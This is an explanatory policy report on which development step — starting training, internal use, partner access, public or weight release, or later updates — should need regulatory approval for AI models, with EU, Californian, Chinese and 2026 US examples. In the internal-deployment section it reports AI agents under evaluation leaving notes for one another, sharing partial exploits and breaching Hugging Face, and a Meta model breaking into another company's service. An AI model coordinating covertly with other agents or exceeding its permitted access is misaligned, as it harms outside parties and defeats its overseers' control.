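# Which act should require approval when AI models are developed continuously and in small steps

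## How a model changes over its life, and what an approval rule needs

An approval regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would legally require a developer to obtain a public authority's consent before a particular act, called the *approval event*. In older fields of regulation, this act is usually easy to identify, such as building a chemical plant or putting a drug on sale. But AI developers make their models through a long series of operations, many of them small, and there is often no clear point at which one model ends and the next begins.

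Suppose a company trains a large language model from scratch over two months. It trains the model further on newer text and code, then tunes it to follow instructions. It uses the result to train a smaller, cheaper model. An engineer averages two variants of the large model because the average scores better than either. Finally, the company connects the model to a web browser and a command line, and customers find that it can now do work it could only describe before. If the finished product worries a regulator, which of these steps should have required approval?

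### The steps of development

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training automatically adjusts the weights, over and over, to bring the output closer to some target. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training, and a released model is a checkpoint that somebody chose to release. Laws usually measure training computation in *FLOP*, floating-point operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

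*Pretraining* comes first and sets all the weights. The model learns general knowledge from an enormous body of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes a smaller run that processed 5.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in about 44 days, on 512 chips at first and then on 1,024.

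In *continued training*, the developer resumes large-scale training of a model it has already made. This changes the weights again, and can use anywhere from a small to a large fraction of the original run's computation. The Olmo team added two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, and each run was under 2 per cent of the pretraining volume.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks, by the original developer or by someone else who has access to the model. It changes some or all of the weights, or adds a small set of new ones. It often takes little computation, but not always. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes two further phases of training on software work for Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built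 on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base model. By that figure, the later training used about three times as much computation as the base model.

*Reinforcement learning* now makes up the larger part of many such efforts. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) used to train Olmo 3. The shared base of the larger model took 1.12 million. Turning that base into a reasoning model, mostly by reinforcement learning, took another 96,561, or about 9 per cent more. Turning it into an ordinary instruction-following model took 7,128, well under 1 per cent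 of the base figure. GPU-hours are a poor guide to FLOP for reinforcement learning, because the chips that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for the model to finish its attempts.

Those shares are no guide to other projects. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapted existing models to Cantonese, the main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, while all the project's other training took 327. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a fixed budget to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, and the trend may not hold at the scale that concerns regulators. If it does, a rule that counts only pretraining will miss a larger share of training each year as models grow.

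*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Only the student's weights change. This can take very little computation, because the teacher's developer has already done most of the computation behind what the student learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. *Merging* takes even less computation. It combines the weights of two or more trained models arithmetically into a new set, with little or no training. The Olmo team merged its two parallel runs into one model this way, and the whole stage, including both runs and the tests, took about a day and a half.

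*Scaffolding* is the software around a model, such as tools, memory and the loops that let it act, check the result and act again. Adding scaffolding doesn't change the weights and needs no training computation, although each use of the model may then need more computation. Developers often fit weights and scaffolding to each other. For example, Cursor trained Composer 2 inside the same software harness that its customers use.

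The amount of computation used to change a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour will change. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 ways of changing an existing model and notes that some can alter behaviour substantially with negligible computation. One example is knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in the weights.

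### Why "model" and "system" do not settle the matter

Laws attach duties to the words "model" and "system", so one might expect a good definition to show when a new model has been created. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents in search of one. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a closely related term but only 43 of a model, many of which explain a model only as part of a system. Much of the wording comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which described a model in 2019 as a representation of the system's surroundings and by 2024 also as a component that turns inputs into outputs.

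Sun and colleagues propose tighter definitions for present-day neural networks. A model is its trained weights plus the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects them. These definitions make components fairly easy to classify. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, belongs to the model. Stored prompts, searchable databases, tools and memory belong to the system. Companies use the terms more loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters outside the weights.

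But the definition classifies parts at a single moment, while an approval rule needs a way to tell whether a model is still the same one after it changes. Taken literally, "trained weights plus architecture" would make every training step produce a new model, which no regulator could use. Sun and colleagues say they do not resolve when a modification is large enough to create a new model. They are also unconvinced by a proposal to divide modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones, which they think shifts the dispute to what "substantial" means. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, treat a model as the same model throughout its developer's later work on it, a legal choice that the technology does not require.

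### Approval, notification and disclosure

A rule can attach three different duties to the same act. One is *approval*, under which the act must wait for a decision. The US Clean Air Act requires this for large new sources of pollution. For example, a chemical plant that emits, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year needs a permit. Medical devices that contain AI also come under an approval regime in the United States. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for later retraining together with the device, so that changes within the plan need no new submission.

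Under *notification*, the developer must tell an authority but need not wait for an answer. For example, US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, required reports from developers who trained models above a compute threshold. *Disclosure* means giving information to users or the public. From December 2027 at the earliest, for instance, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state the expected accuracy in the instructions for use.

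Most AI rules now in force require notification or disclosure, and sometimes require developers to assess and reduce risks, but do not make them wait for consent. These rules are still the best evidence available on how to define an approval event, because their drafters had to write a *trigger*, the test that decides whether a given act counts. Triggers borrowed from notification rules need care, because a trigger that is met too often leads only to needless notices under those rules but would stop work under an approval rule.

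### What a workable event needs

A workable event for triggering approval must meet five conditions. The developer must be able to recognise it beforehand, since nobody can seek permission for an act they identify only afterwards. An outsider must be able to check whether it happened. It must come early enough for a refusal to prevent harm. It must cover the increases in capability that matter. And it must not include every routine update, or the authority will either block ordinary work or start approving applications without proper scrutiny.

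*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, explains why these demands are hard to meet together. It sorts possible thresholds into four families: properties of the developer (such as its headcount), costs of development (such as training compute), properties of the model (such as test results), and impact (such as the number of users). A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, but it can test the finished model only after training and measure downstream impact only after release. The measures most closely tied to harm are therefore available last. By the time a test reveals a dangerous capability, the weights already exist, and staff can use them or a thief can copy them.

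Compute is known early, but it is a weak proxy for risk. Bommasani and colleagues point out that different kinds of model need very different amounts of it, that algorithms keep getting more efficient, and that it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use the model. Developers also now shift computation from training to the time of use, and distillation and machine-generated training data make compute harder to count. Bommasani and colleagues advise using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter and never alone.

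A separate problem is how outsiders can check whether a developer needs approval. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which can lead to widespread "null compliance". Outsiders may be able to rerun a capability test, but confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that both the EU AI Act and the 2023 US order relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

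It is harder than it looks to exclude routine work from an approval trigger, because routine work includes many training runs. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 82 per cent of all computation, excluding the generation of training data, to experiments, failed runs and other preparation, and the other 18 per cent to the runs that produced the released models. In one experiment, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, on 256 chips each for 36 hours, to see which worked best. A rule that required permission to "start a training run" would have applied to all four, before the team could know which of them mattered.

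Models can also keep changing after release. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects feedback from users' sessions, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and puts the new checkpoint into service. If a regulator needed one week per application, Cursor could complete more than thirty such cycles while a single checkpoint was under review. Cursor describes its tests as a guard against the model getting worse, whereas an approval authority would mostly want to know whether the model had become capable of something new.

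Better measurement would ease several of these conflicts, but it would not remove the one that Bommasani and colleagues treat as central: "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries." Under a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a model trained with 0.99 × 10<sup>26</sup> is exempt and one trained with 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> is covered, although they differ by only 2 per cent. All regulation by threshold has this flaw, and the usual response is to accept some arbitrariness at the margin. This works tolerably well when each regulated thing is built once and then changes little, like a factory.

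A rule that applies to each update separately can miss a large change made in small steps. If approval is required only for an update that raises a model's score on some hazardous task by more than 5 points, ten updates of 4 points each can add 40 points without approval. A rule that adds up all the gains since the last approval would catch this, but it would require approval for whichever update takes the total over the limit. That update may be trivial, and the developer may not know which one it is until after the training is done. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues call it essential to address both derivative models and "more continual approaches to model development", but they propose no threshold for either.

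## The acts that could require approval, from starting a training run to public release

Most developers of large models perform a sequence of acts for which a law could require approval. They start a large training run, pass a set point in it, begin using the model inside the company, give selected outsiders access, release the model to the public, sometimes publish its weights, and later update it. A regulator who intervenes early can prevent more harm but knows less about the model.

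### Starting a large training run

Before a training run starts, the developer knows how much computation and what data it plans to use, and how large the model will be. If it rents the chips, the cloud company will notice such a large order, but nobody else necessarily will. The developer can use smaller trial runs to predict the model's general performance, but can't reliably predict which hazardous skills it will have. If an authority refuses permission at this point, it prevents all later harm from the run, including theft of the model's weights, because the weights don't exist yet.

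The EU AI Act can require a developer to notify regulators before a training run starts. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties, once its cumulative training compute (all the computation the rule counts towards training) exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The Act's drafters reasoned that developers can know this before training ends because they reserve computing capacity well in advance. Paragraphs 30 and 31 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines go further by calling for an estimate before the main pretraining run. For example, a developer that decides on 1 March to begin a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 1 April would have to notify the Commission by 15 March.

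The trade publication PPC Land reports that the notice must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, so this is notification, not approval. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

An approval rule could use the same trigger and also require the developer to wait for a decision. The authority would have no model to examine, so it would have to judge the developer by its security, its testing plans, and the results that would make it stop.

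Continuous development makes the start of training harder to identify. Suppose a developer plans a run of 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, then decides to double the training. The total will reach 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the two-week period for the EU notice begins with that second decision. An approval rule would likewise have to cover any training that will take the total over the threshold, whatever the developer calls it. A rule that covered only the start of pretraining would miss most of the computation used to train Cursor's Composer 2.

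### Passing a set point during the run

A law could instead require approval at a set point in training, such as after a certain amount of computation or when a checkpoint reaches a certain test score. By then there is a model to test, and outsiders could repeat the tests if the developer gave them the checkpoint. The results may still understate the danger, because later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often bring out abilities that a half-trained model doesn't show. Refusing approval would stop the model from improving further, but someone could still steal the existing checkpoint.

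Pausing a training run for review can waste a lot of computing time. Leaving Olmo 3's 1,024 chips idle during a one-week review would have wasted about 172,000 GPU-hours, far more than the team later used to turn the base model into a reasoning model. A regulator could avoid most of this idle time by reviewing a copy of the checkpoint while training continued, and requiring its consent only before the next set point, but the model might then acquire a worrying ability during the review.

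Set points work fairly well for continuous development because they depend on how far training has gone, not on where one stage ends. If the law counts total computation, a developer can't avoid the next set point by splitting one long run into five short ones. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, signatories run brief evaluations at set points but can continue training without anyone's consent. They choose the points themselves, for example by compute, date or stage of development.

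### First internal deployment

*Internal deployment* means using a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Staff may use the model to write software, look for security flaws, generate training data or run experiments for its successor. Usually only the company knows when this begins. By then it can test the model, but it may not have finished its pre-launch tests. Refusing approval at this stage could still prevent harm from these uses and limit how many people and programs can access the weights.

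Most AI rules don't apply until after a model is in internal use, but EU law covers some internal use. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to whoever places a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether through a download, a cloud service, a finished application or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). It also includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

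A developer would therefore have placed an unreleased model on the market if it used the model to answer European customers' questions or to screen job applicants in Paris, but probably not if it used the model only to summarise staff meetings. The case is less clear if its engineers used the model to write most of the code for a product that it sells in Europe, since lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that process is "essential".

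The argument for also requiring approval for internal deployment is that a model can do harm before its public release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports two OpenAI researchers' account of a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They traced the breach to early May, when an unreleased model was being evaluated. AI agents that were struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Because the model was unreleased, a rule triggered by public release would not have applied.

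Theft is another reason to require approval for acts that come before release. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same abilities whether or not the company has released the model, and without the safeguards on a public product. A developer might also never release its strongest model. If only release required approval, the company could use that model for its own research, sell weaker models distilled from it, and build a stronger one with it, all without applying to anyone.

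The most common objection is that requiring permission for every trial would slow research, including safety testing. Engineers try out new checkpoints every day, and they can't find out whether a model is dangerous without running it. A rule could exempt testing and apply only when staff start using the model for ordinary work, but it would be safer to base the exemption on the conditions of the test, such as whether the model can reach the internet, than on its purpose. The Hugging Face breach arose from testing, and so did an incident at Meta, also reported by Nolan, in which the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's service after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access.

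Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. An application would reveal an unreleased product, and a collection of applications from every leading developer would attract spies. But regulators of drugs and nuclear plants already handle trade secrets, and officials could examine a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy. Secrecy is a bigger problem for enforcement. Customers and rivals cannot see that a company has failed to apply, so the authority would have to rely on access logs, inspections and whistleblowers.

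A third difficulty is deciding when internal deployment begins. One engineer who asks a new checkpoint to fix a bug is arguably using it, and so are 3,000 employees who work with it all day. A law could draw the line using facts that appear in access logs. For instance, it might require approval once more than 100 employees can use a model, or once the model can make any change to the company's production code. Some companies would then restrict access to stay below the threshold. Such a threshold is no more arbitrary than one based on compute, and a company could tell in advance when it was about to cross it. But if staff get a new checkpoint every week, the approval would have to cover a kind of use rather than a particular checkpoint, or the company would need to apply every week.

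The incidents at OpenAI and Meta are strong evidence that an authority should know about internal use, but weaker evidence that it should have to approve that use, because both involved surprises during testing that an official reading the plans beforehand might also have missed. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute for law and AI policy, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and "greater visibility into internal deployments", all of which would inform the government without making companies wait for approval.

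### First access for outside partners

Many companies let a few customers, testers or security firms use a model before launch. The developer and its partners know about this early access, and the model is usually close to its final form. Refusing approval at this stage can still prevent widespread misuse, and if something goes wrong later, the developer can quickly cut off these few partners.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates with the help of a classified benchmark. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release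 the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The order makes this access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

The order's 30-day period comes before release to partners, who would normally get the model before the public does. Press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release, which sounds like public release. A previous draft did measure the period from public release, and The Information reported that this draft would have had developers share models up to 90 days beforehand.

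The order does not require approval at any point. It sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, and gives officials no power to refuse. Section 3(c) adds that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A commentary in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and that the order invokes none.

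A rule about first outside access also has to specify whether independent testers count as outsiders. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wants American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tests them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, a disclosure law, avoids such a delay to independent testing because its definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives mainly for evaluation.

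### What the US government did after the order

Within weeks, the government had restricted two companies' models. Asia Times reports that Anthropic suspended all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing them. It did so because a Commerce Department directive, issued under export control powers, barred anyone who was not a US national from using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of export controls in this way.

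Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that two weeks later the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. In a notice reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

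The government acted before release in OpenAI's case. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. No American AI company had received such a request before a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of the model's three versions to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

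Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). If Altman's description is right, officials were approving customers as well as a model. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

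Commentators on both the left and the right call the result licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the steps amount to a licensing regime only in combination, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every developer that receives a later request. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already said in June that the order established involuntary preapproval.

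The launch of GPT-5.6 did not legally require approval, since OpenAI described the limit as a request and neither the company nor the press reported a legal order behind it. The difference between a request and an order may have meant little to OpenAI after Anthropic received a binding order two weeks earlier. That order came after release and covered access by foreigners, which is the act that export controls regulate.

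Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August and presented it to selected companies three days later, without publishing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. Reviewers would then see roughly what customers will get, but there would be little time to fix any problems they find.

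According to the same report, the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, and would require a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses the model. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, but only in the last month before release. By then, staff may have been using the model or earlier checkpoints for much longer.

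In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A secret trigger would be a serious defect in a true approval rule, because developers who hadn't seen it couldn't tell which acts require permission.

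### Public release

Public release is the easiest act to observe. Customers, rivals and journalists all notice it, so a developer can't quietly skip applying for approval. The authority can test the version that the public will use, after the developer has done its own tests. Refusing approval at this point is too late to prevent harm inside the company, but it can still prevent misuse by millions of people. A mistaken approval is easier to correct when the company runs the model on its own servers than when anyone can download it, because the company can withdraw a hosted model after release, as Anthropic did within days.

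China regulates mainly at public release. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 2 exempts organisations that don't offer the service to the public in mainland China, so the measures don't cover purely internal deployment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

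In practice, providers complete the filing before they launch, and the regulator can withhold it, so it works more like an approval than the notification its name suggests. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls the process a licensing regime and says that the government has a veto over the AI products its citizens can use. The institute is arguing against similar vetting in the United States, but its description fits how filing works. The review is mostly about content. The official technical requirements of 2024 call for at least 2,000 questions to test what a service generates, and much of the testing focuses on politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful material.

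China has a lighter procedure for services built on a model that has already gone through filing. An application that directly calls such a model, for example through an API, only needs to register with a local office of the regulator, and 105 did so in 2024. The regulator therefore doesn't have to review the same model again for each application. The wording covers applications that call the model directly, which suggests that a company that fine-tunes the model's weights first cannot rely on registration alone.

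Requiring approval shortly before launch also gives officials a lot of leverage, because the developer has already paid for the training and earns nothing from the model until they agree. The James Madison Institute warns that a government could use this leverage to extract concessions unrelated to safety. Conner similarly worries that officials in the American system could secretly demand changes to what a model may say. As safeguards, Conner proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction. A law could also let the developer go ahead if the authority has not answered by a deadline.

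### Release of the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and change them, and nobody can recall them. An authority knows no more about the model than it would before a hosted release, but it can't undo a mistaken approval. This is a reason to require separate approval for releasing the weights, even if the public can already use the model through a website. The safeguards that made the hosted version acceptable may be filters on the company's servers, which don't come with the download.

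Continuous development at first affects the publication of model weights less than the other acts. A published file of weights does not change, so one review can cover it permanently. Other people later fine-tune or merge the weights on their own machines, and the original developer may never learn of these changes.

US policy currently does the opposite and exempts open models. Axios reports that the framework covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models. Nolan points out that the exemption leaves out the models that worry US officials most, the open releases of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But extending the framework would not necessarily cover them, since these companies have little reason to submit models voluntarily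 to the US government.

A US approval rule would also face a constitutional objection. In *Governing AI R&amp;D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as such. But they classify limits on open release or API access as an administrative *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before communicating something. US courts are suspicious of prior restraints, though they have upheld some permit systems that guarantee a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Congress would probably need to write both guarantees into any law that requires approval for publishing weights.

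### A later update

Once a model is in use, the developer may replace it with a newer checkpoint at any time. Users may not notice, particularly if the name stays the same. The developer knows more about the model at this stage than at any earlier point, because it has records of real use and can compare the new version with the old one. Refusing to approve an update prevents only the harm the update would add. If the model is hosted, the company can usually go back to the previous version.

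"Placing on the market" does not work well as a trigger for approving updates. It means *first* availability, and under the Commission's guidelines an updated model is still the same model. If the EU required approval for placing on the market without changing the definition or the guidelines, a developer could get approval once and then improve the model for years. EU law instead covers updates through continuing duties, such as keeping the technical documentation up to date.

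China's rules on algorithms give providers ten working days to report changes to the information they have filed, so the authority may learn of an update only after the public has started using it. Executive Order 14409 does not mention updates, and neither Axios nor Nolan reports anything about them in the framework. Officials agreed to the broad launch of GPT-5.6 in three versions, so the preview covered more than one set of weights. But developers can't tell from this whether a GPT-5.6 with another month of training would need a new review.

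An approval rule can't rely on a company's own version numbers, because the company chooses them. If only a "new model" needed approval, a developer could avoid review by calling a large improvement a minor update. But if every update needed a 30-day review, a developer that updates its model monthly would always have a version under review. Under the reported terms of the American framework, its staff would have only limited access to their newest model year-round.

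## Counting compute across successive training runs

A threshold on cumulative training compute applies whatever a company calls its updates. The developer keeps a running total of the computation that has gone into a model across all stages of training. The legal duty begins when the total passes a set figure, or when the developer plans training that would take it past that figure. For this to work, developers and regulators need to agree on which computation counts and when, if ever, the total resets to zero.

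### Estimating the total

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two formulas. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time in seconds for which they run. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train, so N × L is about 1.33 billion chip-seconds. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes the chips reached half of this, which gives roughly 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

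The second formula starts from the architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters in the model (essentially its weights), and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The formula multiplies by 6 because, for each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights. A token counts each time it is processed. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion.

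This formula suits *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses a tenth of them, putting all its weights into the formula overstates the computation about tenfold.

Neither formula fits reinforcement learning well. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per weight for each token, and using them to adjust the weights takes about six. The second formula counts only the adjustment. In the first formula, U can be much lower than in pretraining, because chips can be idle for much of reinforcement learning, as they were for Olmo 3. A developer that reused its value of U from pretraining would badly overstate the number of operations performed.

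The Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, provided they document their assumptions. An estimate of 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is therefore acceptable if the true figure lies between 0.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

### What belongs in the total

As a general rule, the European Commission counts all computation that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Developers can leave out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), because these only measure the model. They can also leave out failed experiments and exploratory research that improved the model only through what it taught the staff. The computation used to train a separate reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning, doesn't count either. Further rules cover machine-generated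 data, the teacher models used in distillation, and merged weights.

These exclusions make sense if the aim is to describe the model, but they make the total harder for outsiders to check. Most of the computation for Olmo 3 went into experiments and other preparation, so an inspector who knew only the team's total chip-hours would get a figure more than five times too high. Correcting it would require records of which runs contributed to the final weights, and only the developer has those.

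No official European technical standard specifies how to count compute across successive training runs. The Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

### One model from pretraining onwards

The European Commission reads the word "model" broadly because developers distil, compress and merge models as they work. Under this reading, a model's lifecycle begins when its developer starts the large pretraining run and includes everything that the developer, or a contractor acting for it, later does to the model, before or after release.

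Counting compute across successive runs prevents a developer from escaping the threshold by dividing its training into small runs, giving each result a new name, or hiring another company to do the last stage. The count also includes training after release. The Commission expects a developer whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, although a company could read the AI Act as exempting later training, because a recital describes the total as covering methods that improve the model "prior to deployment". Under the Commission's approach, a company such as Cursor, which keeps training its model with feedback from users, would keep adding to its total.

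The drawback is that no later step by the same developer ever creates a new model. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission of a model trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, then trains it further over the next three years until the total reaches 20 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total is now almost 17 times the original, but the model still counts as the same one and has no new threshold to cross. The continuing duties in EU law limit the harm, but under a rule that required approval once per model, the approval given to the first version would still cover the final version three years later.

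An approval rule could keep the broad definition and require a new approval each time the total doubled. In this example, the developer would need to apply again at 2.4, 4.8, 9.6 and 19.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Nobody would have to decide whether the model was "new". However, the gaps between applications would grow as the total did, and a small but important piece of training could take place without a new approval.

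It is also unclear how to count branches. Suppose a developer spends 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a base model, then makes one version for programming and another for medicine, spending 0.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> on each. Including the base model, each version took 0.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the whole project took 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both versions are the same model under the lifecycle rule, which suggests adding all the computation together. But the counting rule covers only computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the medical training contributed nothing to the programming version.

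The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An approval law that relied on a broad meaning of "model" would be safer if the statute stated that meaning. The Commission's reading also applies only to the original developer. If another company modifies the model, a separate test compares the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original model.

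### California's definition

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Including integer operations matters because chips can do some of a model's arithmetic in whole numbers. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

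The law applies to any person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A developer can therefore be covered before it has made a model that meets the definition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. None of the duties requires a developer to get the state's approval.

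The definition in SB 53 includes no formula or margin of error, and it doesn't specify whether failed experiments count. These gaps matter little for a developer that uses five times the threshold, but they can affect whether a developer near the threshold is counted as exceeding it.

### A model that crosses the line in its last stage

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the second formula, this takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company then trains the model on another 10 trillion tokens and finishes with reinforcement learning that takes 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

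| Stage | Computation added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 30 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Continued training, 10 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The EU threshold is easy to apply here. The model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly 14 per cent of the way through pretraining. The company could calculate this in advance, so it should have notified the Commission before the run began or soon after.

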